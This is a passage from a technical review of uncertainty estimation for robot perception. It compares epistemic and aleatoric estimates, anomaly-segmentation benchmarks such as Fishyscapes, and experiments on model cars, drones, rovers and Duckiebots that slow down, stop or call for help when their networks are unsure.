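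Even the direction of the error depends on how the network is trained. With more CIFAR-10 training images, the aleatoric estimate rose in tests by de Jong and colleagues but fell in tests by Wimmer and colleagues. The results may differ because de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on the smaller samples to avoid underfitting. A network that sees a few images many times can memorise them and become confident, whereas one that trains briefly remains unsure.

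Pretraining also weakens the separation between the two estimates. De Jong and colleagues took three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each on CIFAR-10. The copies disagreed very little, and each estimate closely followed changes in the other kind of uncertainty, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.99. Robot engineers often start from a pretrained network when they have few recordings of their own, and an ensemble built from one set of pretrained weights may disagree much less than five separately trained networks.

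### Unfamiliar shapes and known answers

Wimmer and colleagues tested unfamiliar objects by training classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showing them random polygons. The polygons raised both estimates from a deep ensemble, but almost only the epistemic estimate from a *Laplace approximation*, which places a bell curve around the weights of a single trained network.

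Another test casts doubt on how cleanly the Laplace approximation separates the two kinds of uncertainty. When the rectangles gradually became squares, the right answer became ambiguous, so the aleatoric estimate should have risen. It did in the ensemble, but the Laplace approximation again raised mainly the epistemic estimate. The Laplace approximation appears to have labelled most uncertainty as epistemic, whatever the cause.

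To compare the estimates with known answers, Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs from 13 real tables of data and generated the outputs from mathematical functions with known noise. They could then calculate the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty at every point. When only variance counted as epistemic uncertainty, the two true values had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for an ensemble, 0.50 for dropout and 0.57 for an evidential network, so the ensemble mixed the two kinds of uncertainty no more than it should have. All three methods mixed them too much when epistemic uncertainty also included the error that the networks share.

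These tests used tables of numbers, so the results may not carry over to camera images. They do show that a high correlation between the two estimates is weak evidence against the split, though a low one is equally weak evidence for it because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate. In the same tests, the methods that mixed the estimates least were not always the most accurate.

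Some newer designs aim for low correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own part of the network, and trains the epistemic estimate on prediction error and the aleatoric estimate on persistent disagreement between labels. The correlation fell substantially on five benchmarks without a loss of accuracy. Each estimate also tracked the quantity it was meant to measure, which is stronger evidence of separation than low correlation alone. *HybridFlow* (2025) also reports low correlations, from a single model.

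Another option is to combine two unrelated scores instead of using the formula. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the entropy of an ordinary network with a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, in units of their usual spread. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was the best detector of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs.

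The score succeeded partly because the team had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the feature-density method from the previous section, came last in the same test with an ROC area of 0.675. It needs no corrupted images for training, so the contrast suggests that knowing the change in advance mattered more than measuring density.

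An uncertainty estimate that mixes epistemic and aleatoric causes can still predict errors well. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs more severely, accuracy fell below 25%, but the uncertainty scores separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, this separation worsened along with accuracy. A robot that uses uncertainty only to decide when to stop may therefore not need separate estimates, but if its network was trained on a small set of images, the uncertainty scores may become unreliable in the same scenes where accuracy drops.

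### From a new scene to a new object

Most of these tests change the entire input, but a cone in a familiar corridor changes only a small part of it. A method that detects changes to the entire input may miss the cone.

Wizgall and colleagues found such a reversal with chemical measurements of wine. They trained models on white wines and used the epistemic estimate to pick out red ones. Red wines differ so much overall that the distance to the training data identified them almost perfectly. The team then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that the reds differed in how their properties combined. The ROC areas changed as follows:

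| Method | All wines | Wines at equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the training data | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian process on constrained features | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The last row shows that the information was still there, but the ensemble recovered only a little of it and the other methods hardly any. The corridor with a cone resembles the harder test because most of the image is ordinary and the cone is a small departure from a familiar pattern.

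Averaging uncertainty over a whole camera image makes the problem worse. The cone described at the start covered 0.4% of the pixels. If those pixels had ten times the usual uncertainty, the image average would rise by only 3.6%. To match the 75% rise that Kendall and Gal measured when their depth network moved indoors, the cone's pixels would need almost 190 times the usual uncertainty.

The average also depends on harmless features of the scene. Segmentation networks are uncertain along the borders of objects, so an image with more borders scores higher. Christensen and colleagues noticed that an average could mark every large lung nodule as unfamiliar and every small one as familiar. Dividing the total uncertainty by the length of the borders worked best on those images. They also considered scoring only the most uncertain 10-by-10-pixel patch, so that an empty corridor around the cone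 would not lower the score. A robot can avoid choosing among these scores by keeping the map of uncertainty and checking the pixels in its path.

Kendall and Gal saw higher epistemic uncertainty on rare objects, such as people in a dataset of mostly empty rooms, but these were examples chosen for display. Measuring how often a method finds unknown objects requires many images in which those objects' pixels are labeled.

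### Fishyscapes

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first public test for detecting unfamiliar objects in street scenes. A network first learns to label images from Cityscapes, a collection recorded from a car in European cities. It then receives similar images that contain objects outside its classes, and a method must score how likely each pixel is to belong to such an object. In one example, a standard network confidently labelled a tiger as a person.

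The benchmark has three parts:

- *Static* contains 1,000 hidden test images made by pasting objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes scenes, some with artificial fog.
- *Web* uses objects collected from the internet and changes every three months, so nobody can tune a method to a fixed set.
- *Lost & Found* contains 275 hidden test images of real objects left on the road, most of them small.

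Participants submit a program and never see the test images. Otherwise, they could train a detector for the particular objects in the test, and its score would indicate little about how well it detects other objects.

Because unknown objects cover few pixels, Blum and colleagues rank methods by average precision instead of the ROC area. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unknown object, and average precision is its mean over all detection rates. A random score has an average precision equal to the share of all pixels that belong to unknown objects, which is 0.3% in Lost & Found. They also measure the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the unknown-object pixels.

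| Score | Average precision, real objects | False alarms, real objects | Average precision, pasted objects | False alarms, pasted objects | Segmentation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 44.8% | 15.4% | 39.8% | 80.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.8% | 38.5% | 48.7% | 15.5% | 73.8 |
| Feature density, nearest neighbours | 3.5% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 20.2% | 80.3 |
| Feature density, learned, several layers | 4.3% | 47.2% | 62.1% | 17.4% | 80.3 |
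| Extra class for unknown pixels | 10.3% | 22.1% | 45.0% | 19.4% | 70.4 |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3% | 47.4% | 31.3% | 84.6% | 70.5 |

The pasted objects are those in Static. The dropout score is the mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy formula. It beat softmax entropy on both real and pasted objects, which supports using disagreement to detect unknown objects. However, the retrained dropout network was worse at its main task, with a segmentation quality of 73.8 instead of 80.3. Segmentation quality is the average overlap between predicted and true regions on ordinary Cityscapes images, where 100 is perfect. The comparison did not include a deep ensemble.

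None of the scores could be used as a direct command to stop. If 3,000 of a million pixels from the real images belong to an unknown object, then at the threshold that finds 2,850 of them, dropout also flags about 384,000 ordinary pixels. A planner could ignore isolated pixels or those outside its path, but over a third of the scene would still be flagged.

Learned feature density ranked first on the pasted objects but near the bottom on the real ones. On the Web images, its average precision fell from 78.9% in March 2019 to 41.9% in June, when the set had new objects and a more realistic pasting procedure, while dropout's rose from 52.1% to 54.7%. Some of the density method's success in March probably came from detecting signs of the pasting.

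The real images came from the same type of camera as the Cityscapes images, but they showed housing estates, industrial areas and car parks that look different from the Cityscapes streets. Several methods raised false alarms across these ordinary surroundings. As with the repainted corridor, the scores responded to unfamiliar but harmless surroundings as well as to the object on the road.

### Dirichlet networks and unknown objects

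The Dirichlet network performed best in the unfamiliar surroundings, with an average precision on real objects more than three times that of any other method in the table. Like the evidential networks in the previous section, it outputs a distribution over class probabilities, but its training also includes examples that represent unfamiliar inputs.

Blum and colleagues used the pixels that Cityscapes leaves outside its classes as examples of unfamiliar things. The loss rewards a narrow distribution around the correct class on ordinary pixels, but on these examples it rewards a flat distribution, in which every set of class probabilities is equally likely. This directly trains the network to be uncertain about some unfamiliar things, which the ordinary evidential loss does not do.

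The stand-ins alone cannot explain the result, because the network with an extra class for unknown pixels learned from the same examples and reached an average precision of only 10.3%. Blum and colleagues suggest that the Dirichlet network was better at separating unknown objects from ordinary surroundings that looked unusual.

It also missed many object pixels. A threshold low enough to find 95% of the pixels in pasted objects also flagged 84.6% of the ordinary pixels. High precision with so many false alarms means that the network gave some object pixels the highest scores and others very low ones. A robot would receive a clear warning about some obstacles and none about others. Training was also often unstable, and segmentation quality fell by almost ten points.

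### Information that the output leaves out

Disagreement and entropy are both computed from the network's outputs, which may not reflect a clear difference inside the network. In the earlier two-weight example, weight decay made every network in an ensemble ignore the cone, so their steering angles agreed. But the "cone" feature still changes from 0 to 1, so a density estimate on the features would detect a value never seen in training.

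The results on pasted objects support this argument. Softmax entropy and the density methods used the same trained network and had the same segmentation quality. Average precision was 15.4% for entropy, 40.9% for density in a single layer, and 62.1% for density across several layers. Different layers therefore seem to hold different information about an unknown object, and the final output loses much of it.

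On real objects, the advantage nearly disappeared. Average precision rose only from 2.9% to 4.3%, although the nearest-neighbour version reduced false alarms from 44.8% to 30.0%. Features contain more information than the output, but some of it describes harmless details, such as the surface of a car park. The output omits these details because they do not affect the task. A density score cannot distinguish them from unfamiliar details that matter for driving.

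How the network learned its features also matters. Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances, to eight neural-network methods. The correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty rose by about 0.1 for the four methods that estimate it from the features of one network, but did not change for ensembles and dropout. Preserving differences between inputs in the features helps only if the uncertainty estimate uses those features.

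### Road-obstacle benchmarks in 2026

Researchers still use Fishyscapes, usually alongside newer datasets. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows results on the Fishyscapes Static and Lost & Found sets, RoadAnomaly, and SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark with separate sets for unusual objects in general and for obstacles on the road.

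Scores have risen considerably since the 2019 results. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) builds on Mask2Anomaly, a detector that scores whole regions instead of separate pixels. On the Lost & Found validation images, average precision rose from 46.0% to 69.5%. On Static, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 2.3%. These validation images are public, unlike the test images used in 2019, so comparing the two sets of figures gives only a rough measure of progress.

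The same comparison shows why the choice of measure matters. Average precision on Lost & Found rose by 23.5 percentage points, while the ROC area rose only from 0.936 to 0.960. Because so few pixels belong to objects, a detector with an ROC area above 0.9 can still produce many false alarms.

Both of the 2026 methods use models trained on images paired with text, and neither relies on separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. This pretraining also changes what "unseen" means, because a traffic cone that is absent from every driving image may still have appeared in the captioned photographs.

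## Robots that meet obstacles missing from their training

Benchmarks such as Fishyscapes test methods on still images, but a moving robot needs a warning early enough to stop. A distant obstacle covers only a few pixels, and by the time it fills the image the robot may be about to hit it. Experiments on model cars, drones and simulated rovers have tested which uncertainty estimates respond to unfamiliar surroundings and objects, and whether they respond in time.

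### One driving network with both estimates

In *Perceptual Attention-based Predictive Control*, Lee, Zakharov and colleagues (2019) placed unfamiliar objects in front of a one-fifth-scale self-driving car whose network estimated both kinds of uncertainty. The network had learned to drive by imitating a computer controller that followed the track using GPS and motion sensors. It estimated aleatoric uncertainty with a variance output and epistemic uncertainty from the spread across 25 dropout runs. The system ran 20 times per second.

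When an unfamiliar object appeared in the car's path, the epistemic estimate changed drastically, while the aleatoric estimate changed much less. The team therefore used only the epistemic estimate to trigger an emergency stop, with the threshold set at 3 to 10 times its highest value in normal driving.

This result is expected from the definitions of the two uncertainties, and it comes from a driving network facing real and simulated obstacles. However, Lee and colleagues plot only the epistemic response and describe the aleatoric one in words. The result may also depend on the training data. The computer controller presumably steered much the same way each time it reached a given bend, so the variance output had little noise to learn. Recordings of human drivers would contain more noise, and a variance output trained on them might respond differently to a strange object.

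The epistemic estimate rose early only because the team changed which parts of the image the network received. Their previous network also used dropout but received the whole image, and its variance rose only when the car was close to the object. In the new design, one network predicts the car's path as a curve in the 128-by-64-pixel camera image, and the software cuts out four windows along that curve. The smallest, 32 by 32 pixels, surrounds the farthest point and stays at full resolution. The software shrinks the larger windows to the same size, and a second network uses all four to produce a driving command and the two uncertainty estimates. An 8-by-8-pixel object covers 0.8% of the full image but 6% of the smallest window.

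With five simulated objects, the older network raised the alarm at average distances of 0 to 2.5 m, and the new one at 5.5 to 7.5 m. With three real objects, the averages were 0.3 to 0.7 m for the older network and 10 m or more for the new one. At 5 m/s, a car covers 0.7 m in 0.14 seconds and 10 m in 2 seconds. Both networks measured epistemic uncertainty with dropout, so even a sound estimate can be useless if the obstacle is too small in the network's input.

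The new design missed a beer can in simulation and a detergent container on the real track. Both were inside the smallest window, but the epistemic estimate gave no meaningful signal. Lee and colleagues suggest that these objects looked too much like the training images. As the car came closer, the smallest window moved past the object, so the network never received a close-up image of it at full resolution.

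The network's internal responses suggest a related cause. In one of the larger windows, an early layer responded about equally to a new object and to the edge of the track, but after two more convolutional layers, only the response to the track edge remained. Feature collapse, described earlier, starts the same way.

The same group had earlier built a car with three networks, which steer from the left camera, the right camera and GPS. In *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the car adds the two uncertainty estimates for each network and follows the network with the lowest total variance. It kept driving when several sensors failed, while a car steered by a single network crashed when its input became noisy.

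That test did not include obstacles, and the rule could be dangerous when there are any. A GPS signal contains no information about an object on the track, so the GPS network's variance would stay the same. If both camera networks became uncertain, the car would follow the GPS network into the obstacle.

### Slowing down where the networks disagree

Kahn and colleagues use disagreement to control a robot's speed instead of triggering a stop. They rejected a variance output for this purpose because nothing in its training makes it rise on unfamiliar inputs. Their collision networks, which combine bootstrapping and dropout, give each planned trajectory a cautious collision probability,

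P = L(mean score + λ × standard deviation of the scores),

where L is the function that converts a score to a probability and λ sets the degree of caution. The planner multiplies P by the square of the speed and adds the result to the cost of departing from the task, such as flying forward at a set speed.

Suppose λ is 1 and the mean score is −4. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, P is 2.9%. If the standard deviation is 3, P is 27%, about nine times as high. The robot would then have to drive at a third of the speed to keep the collision cost the same.

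The team tested this on robots that were still learning. A robot has to experience some collisions to learn what causes them, so the team aimed to keep those collisions slow. In simulation, a drone learned to fly at 0.5 m/s in a space with a single post. With λ = 0, it came close to that speed but had fast crashes during training. Raising λ slowed both the crashes and the learning. At large values of λ, the drone never reached its best performance.

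Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty term helped only by slowing the drone everywhere by replacing the term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make training safer, and a constant of 100 did so only by making the drone much too slow. A higher penalty for collisions did not help either. The disagreement between networks therefore seems to have been highest where caution was most useful.

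A real drone learning to fly around an obstacle at 1.6 m/s also crashed less often when the planner used uncertainty, but it took longer to approach its target speed. On a model car, the uncertainty term reduced crashes above 0.6 m/s by 13%. The team ran only two experiments per setting on the car. With or without the uncertainty term, the car ended up avoiding collisions in almost 70% of runs. The real robots used 5 bootstrapped networks instead of the 50 in simulation because they had to compute their commands in real time.

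The obstacle in these experiments was unfamiliar only at the start, because the robot then trained on its own crashes. The experiments show that disagreement can guide a robot that is still learning, but they do not test how a fully trained robot would respond to a new kind of object.

### Falling back on a cautious planner

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) doubt that ensembles and dropout give accurate uncertainty estimates on images very unlike the training data. They add a separate novelty detector to the robot's collision predictor. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs an approximation of the image from them. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score.

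The robot follows its collision predictor when the image is familiar, but switches to a cautious planner and collects new training data when the image is novel. In familiar types of environment, it drove 50% faster than with the cautious planner alone. The robot can therefore start work in a building before anyone has trained it there, and drive faster once it has learned from the data it collects.

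A needless alarm only delays this robot, but a missed alarm is more serious because the robot then drives fast based on a prediction that may be wrong. If the novelty score covers the whole image, it may also miss the cone in the corridor and slow the robot because of the green paint.

### Redrawing the image to ignore harmless changes

To ignore the green paint but respond to the cone, a method would have to measure how much an unfamiliar feature affects the collision prediction. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, do this by redrawing the camera image as several familiar-looking images and feeding them to the collision predictor.

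They use a variational autoencoder, which describes an image by a bell curve over 32 numbers instead of a fixed list. Each random draw from the bell curve produces a slightly different picture. The part that turns the numbers back into pictures learned only from training images, so its pictures tend to look like them. A convolutional collision predictor then estimates the time to collision for each picture and a planned sequence of steering commands. It does so with randomly varied weights or with different networks from an ensemble. From 100 such predictions, the software calculates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the robot calls for human help when

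μ − βσ < 2 seconds.

The number β sets how cautious the robot is. Suppose β is 2 and the mean time to collision is 5 seconds. If σ is 0.5, the left side is 4 seconds and the robot continues. If σ is 2, the left side is 1 second and the robot calls for help, although the mean is still 5 seconds.

In the green corridor, the redrawn pictures might show white, grey or beige walls, but always in the same places. The predicted times would then be similar, and σ would stay low. With a cone ahead, some pictures might show a familiar object in its place and others empty floor. The predicted times would then differ, and σ would rise.

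The Bayesian prediction described earlier averages over the possible weights W of the network. This method also averages over the redrawn pictures x and the lists of numbers z that could describe the camera image x*:

p(y | x*, D) = ∭ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) p(x | z) p(z | x*) dW dx dz.

The formula leaves out the steering commands, which stay the same for every picture. The resulting spread includes both disagreement about the weights and uncertainty about which familiar scene the image most resembles.

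The step from x* to z is a weak point because it relies on another neural network that was also trained without cones. McAllister and colleagues expect this network to filter out features that hardly varied in the training images, and the redrawing step to fill in typical replacements. This helps with paint but could also erase the cone. If every redrawn picture showed an empty floor, the predictions would agree and the robot would drive on. The team acknowledges that this network may fail on unfamiliar images and that the method offers no guarantee.

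### Simulated cones and a real building

To compare methods, the team used recorded drives to calculate the share of crashes each method would have avoided, assuming that a call for help always prevents the crash. They varied β to see how this share changed with the amount of time the car drove itself. They tested four predictors, each with and without redrawing: a plain network, dropout, bootstrapping and *Bayes by Backprop*, which learns a distribution for each weight. They also tested the autoencoder's novelty score on its own.

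One simulated test kept the layout from training but gave the walls and floors unfamiliar textures. Redrawing improved the results with every predictor. The novelty score did far worse than every other method.

Another test used an environment with orange-and-white traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. Redrawing again improved on the corresponding predictor, at least in the range where the car drove itself most of the time. The team also mapped the uncertainty along one drive in each environment. It was low in the training environment and high in the test environment when a cone was in view. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the benefit is hard to state exactly.

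For the real test, a small remote-controlled car supplied 53,018 short recorded motions from one building for training and 29,138 from another for testing. The buildings differed in their corridor widths, floors, walls and ceilings. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself for 50%, 70% or 90% of the time:

| Method | New building, 50% | New building, 70% | New building, 90% | Training building, 90% |
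|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Plain network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 | 88.7 |
| Plain network and novelty score | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 | 88.7 |
| Plain network with redrawing | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 | 86.0 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 91.1 |
| Dropout with redrawing | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 | 90.9 |
| Bootstrap | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 | 92.5 |
| Bootstrap with redrawing | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 | 93.0 |

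Using the novelty score to decide when to call for help averted fewer crashes than calling at random would. Calling 10% of the time averted 7.6% of crashes and calling half the time averted 23.6%, while random calls would avert roughly 10% and 50%. Images that looked unusual were therefore less likely than average to come just before a crash. One possible reason is that an autoencoder can easily rebuild an image taken close to a plain wall.

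Combining the novelty score with the plain network's prediction made no difference in the training building at 90% autonomy. In the new building, it cut the share of crashes averted from 50.7% to 7.6%. Much of the new building looked unfamiliar in ways that were irrelevant to collisions, so the robot called for help at the wrong moments. The score also did not reliably indicate novelty, because its values for the two buildings overlapped considerably.

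Disagreement between networks was more useful. At 90% autonomy, the bootstrap averted 3.8 percentage points more crashes than the plain network in the training building and 14.5 points more in the new one. An epistemic estimate should help more in the new building, where the training data were less relevant. Dropout was less consistent, averting more crashes than the plain network at 90% autonomy but fewer at 50%.

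Redrawing added little to the bootstrap, which gained 1.8 points at 50% autonomy and lost 1.2 at 90%. Dropout gained 6.9 points at 50% autonomy and nothing at 90%. In the simulated cone test, the benefit appeared when the car drove itself most of the time, but in the real building it disappeared under that condition.

These percentages measure how well the methods worked in a new building, not around new obstacles. The evidence that redrawing helps with an unseen cone comes only from the simulation.

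### Finding the unfamiliar part of an image

A robot can also measure novelty separately for each part of an image and avoid the areas that look unfamiliar. Pohland and Tomlin (2024) tested this on a simulated lunar rover in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*. The rover's network classified types of terrain, such as smooth ground and the edge of a crater. Its training images contained no people or human-made objects, but in the tests the rover had to drive around an astronaut, a habitat and sets of ladders.

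PaRCE produces a score for the whole image and a map of how familiar each region is. The whole-image score is the classifier's confidence multiplied by the estimated probability that the image resembles the training set. That probability depends on how well an autoencoder reconstructs the image. If the classifier is 95% confident but the image has a 20% chance of being familiar, the score is 19%. The rover treats anything below 80% as unsafe.

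To make the map, the software divides the image into regions of similar appearance and removes one at a time. A network trained on familiar scenes fills each gap using the surrounding pixels. It can usually reconstruct a missing patch of lunar soil but not a missing astronaut, so a large error marks the region as unfamiliar.

Pohland and Tomlin ran each version of the rover ten times in each of five situations. Some versions backed up and turned when they detected something unfamiliar. Others discarded planned paths that crossed unfamiliar regions and took the best remaining one:

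| Information used | Response | Reached the goal in time | Collided (summary) | Collided (mean of the five situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% | 70% |
| Whole-image score | Turn | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Regional map | Turn | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Regional map | Choose another path | 88% | 8% | 16% |
| Both | Turn | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 4% | 14% |

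The last two columns should agree, but the paper's summary does not match its detailed results for the four versions that use the map. For the version that uses both scores and chooses another path, the collision rate is 4% in the summary but averages 14% in the detailed results. By either figure, familiarity information prevented most of the collisions.

The whole-image score alone prevented collisions mainly by keeping the rover from making progress. When the goal was in front of the habitat, the rover using only this score ran out of time in all ten attempts, while the rover without any familiarity information reached the goal every time without a collision. A habitat in view made the whole image unfamiliar, even when the route was clear. With the regional map, the rover could identify which directions to avoid.

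Some collisions remained because the camera had a narrow view and the rover had no memory of obstacles that had left that view. The ladders caused most of these collisions. When the rover had to drive around both sets, the version with both scores and path selection still collided in half of its attempts. Computing a map took about 0.42 seconds, during which a rover at its top speed of 0.8 m/s travels 33 cm.

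Pohland and Tomlin also compared the whole-image score with other estimates on two tasks: separating correct classifications from mistakes on familiar terrain, and separating correctly classified familiar images from images with unseen objects. The values are ROC areas:

| Score | Mistakes on familiar terrain | Images with unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.92 | 0.81 |
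| Ensemble | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| PaRCE | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The ensemble was best at predicting mistakes on familiar terrain but no better than entropy at detecting unseen objects. PaRCE was far better at detecting them. On the simulated Moon, only the solid objects were unfamiliar, so novelty was a good sign of danger. A novelty score performed worse than chance in the real-car experiment, where the new building's floors, walls and ceilings were also unfamiliar and most of those differences were harmless.

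A regional map would still have trouble with harmless changes on the route. A newly painted stretch of floor, for example, could look as unfamiliar as a ladder.

### Warnings that come too late

Computing time is a bigger problem on cheap robots. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (2021), Yuhas, Feng and colleagues put a novelty detector on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot from the open-source Duckietown project. Its computer, a Raspberry Pi 3B+, was about as powerful as an old phone and could not run a second neural network alongside the detector, so the robot followed its lane with conventional image processing. The detector therefore did not measure the uncertainty of a navigation network.

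The detector uses a variational autoencoder but does not reconstruct the image while driving. It scores each image by how far the bell curve describing it is from the standard bell curve that training favours. The team trained the autoencoder on 2,350 street photographs and then on 620 images of an empty lane on the test track. They set the alarm threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for familiar images.

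In each of 40 runs, the robot drove towards one of four kinds of obstacle from 70 cm away. It stopped in time in 35 runs (87.5%) and hit the obstacle in the other five. Before each collision, the camera had captured at least one image with a score above the threshold, but the detector finished processing that image only after the impact.

The collisions occurred because the detector's processing time varied from image to image. In some collision runs, the camera captured the decisive image earlier than in runs that ended safely. The camera took 30 images per second, but the detector processed only 288 images across all 40 runs, and in at least one run it processed just two. Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the operating system was partly responsible, because it did not guarantee the detector regular processing time.

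The success rate does not show how well the robot would have done without false alarms. With a threshold at the 80th percentile, about one familiar image in five would trigger a stop. The detector processed about seven images per run, so if their scores were independent, the chance of at least one alarm on an empty track would be 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. Successive images look alike, so the true figure is probably lower. The alarms were not purely random, since 20 of the 35 successful stops happened within 20 cm of the obstacle. According to Duckietown's account of the project, a lower threshold made the robot stop farther from the obstacle but caused more false alarms.

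A later demonstration, *Demo Abstract: Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection on a Mobile Robot* (2022), used a faster computer and an operating system modified for real-time work. Someone dropped confetti in front of a Duckiebot to simulate snow. The detector always responded within 800 milliseconds, and the robot stopped before it hit anything or left the road. On a clear track, the robot reached the end without a false alarm. An object-detection network running at the same time used up the robot's remaining memory. Confetti changes much of the image at once, so it is probably easier to detect than a single distant object.

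### Belief in sets of turns: a racing car

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, used a full-size student racing car to test a different way to represent missing knowledge. The car drives between lines of coloured traffic cones. Its classifier assigns each camera image to one of seven road layouts: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. A hard turn bends by more than 60 degrees.

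The classifier is a random-set network. An ordinary network divides a total of 1 among single classes, while a random-set network can also assign part of that total to sets of classes. For example, it might give 0.5 to "left-medium", 0.3 to the set "left-medium or left-hard" and 0.2 to the set of all seven layouts. The 0.3 means that the evidence supports a fairly sharp left turn but does not show how sharp, and the 0.2 does not favor any layout.

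The belief in a set is the sum of the amounts given to it and to all smaller sets inside it. The belief in "left-medium" is therefore 0.5, and the belief in "left-medium or left-hard" is 0.8. To get ordinary probabilities, the software can split each set's amount equally among its members. "Left-medium" then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.68, and "left-hard" has 0.18. The entropy of these probabilities measures the uncertainty.

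The random-set network classified 75.5% of 184 ordinary test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard convolutional network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. With only three classes (left, straight and right), the figures were 87.5%, 81.1% and 82.6% respectively. Most of the random-set network's mistakes confused turns in the same direction.

The team also collected 268 images that should make the network uncertain and kept them out of the training data. They show cones placed at random, fallen cones, and turns where the cones form a junction or an unclear curve. The random-set network's entropy was clearly higher on these images than on ordinary ones. The standard network's entropy was lower on average, even though it was wrong more often.

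These images mix ambiguity with novelty. A confusing turn resembles the fork in the corridor, where more recordings might not reveal which way to go. A fallen cone is a familiar object in an unfamiliar position, which the network could learn to interpret from training images of fallen cones. Cones scattered at random may not mark any track, in which case none of the seven answers is correct. A rise in entropy over the whole collection cannot show which of these the network responds to. None of the images tests the network on an unseen kind of object, because upright cones appear throughout the training data.

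The car's software uses the entropy to adjust the speed that its planner requests:

| Entropy | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% of the request |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Stop |

The maximum entropy for seven classes is 2.81 bits, so the car slows down only when the network is very uncertain. If four layouts were equally likely and the rest impossible, the entropy would be 2 bits and the car would continue at full speed.

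On a regular track, the car kept close to the requested speed for about the first 35 seconds. It then slowed briefly at more complex turns, and between 50 and 80 seconds it nearly stopped several times. The car drove more cautiously on a track with random and fallen cones, where the entropy often exceeded 2.6 between 15 and 45 seconds and the speed repeatedly dropped almost to zero. Manchingal and colleagues plot the car's speed during these drives but don't report how often it would have left the track without the slowdowns. Some of the near-stops on the regular track may have been false alarms.

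The speed rule also discards the information that sets of classes provide. A network that assigns everything to the set of all seven layouts has no evidence for any of them, while one that assigns one seventh to each layout separately predicts that each will occur equally often. Both cases give the same seven probabilities, with an entropy of 2.81 bits, so the car stops in both.

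## Separating safe from unsafe driving

The racing car slowed down whenever the entropy of its network's output rose above one of a few fixed thresholds. Thresholds like these determine how many failures an alarm catches and how often it stops a vehicle unnecessarily. Most of the evidence on how to choose them comes from driving simulators, where researchers can produce hundreds of failures without damaging anything.

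### From a stream of scores to an alarm

A navigation network can produce an uncertainty score for every image, ten or more times per second. A single frame with strong glare may score high although nothing is wrong, so alarm software often smooths the scores before comparing them with a threshold. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) averages the last k scores. Its tool, SelfOracle, scores an image by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it, so it is a novelty detector and does not measure the driving network's uncertainty. The procedure for setting the alarm works with either kind of score.

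Designers set the threshold using scores from normal driving, because nobody can record unforeseen failures in advance. Stocco and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these scores. For one set of images, its shape α was 15 and its rate β was 392, so the mean score, α/β, was 0.038. With this curve, a threshold of about 0.065 would trigger alarms on 1% of normal scores, and lowering it to about 0.056 would raise that to 5%.

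Suppose the scores stay near 0.038 and the software averages the last five. A single frame that scores 0.10 raises the average only to 0.050, below the alarm threshold of 0.065. If the score instead jumps to 0.08 and stays there, the average passes the threshold at the fourth unusual frame. At ten frames per second, averaging delays the alarm by 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 4 m.

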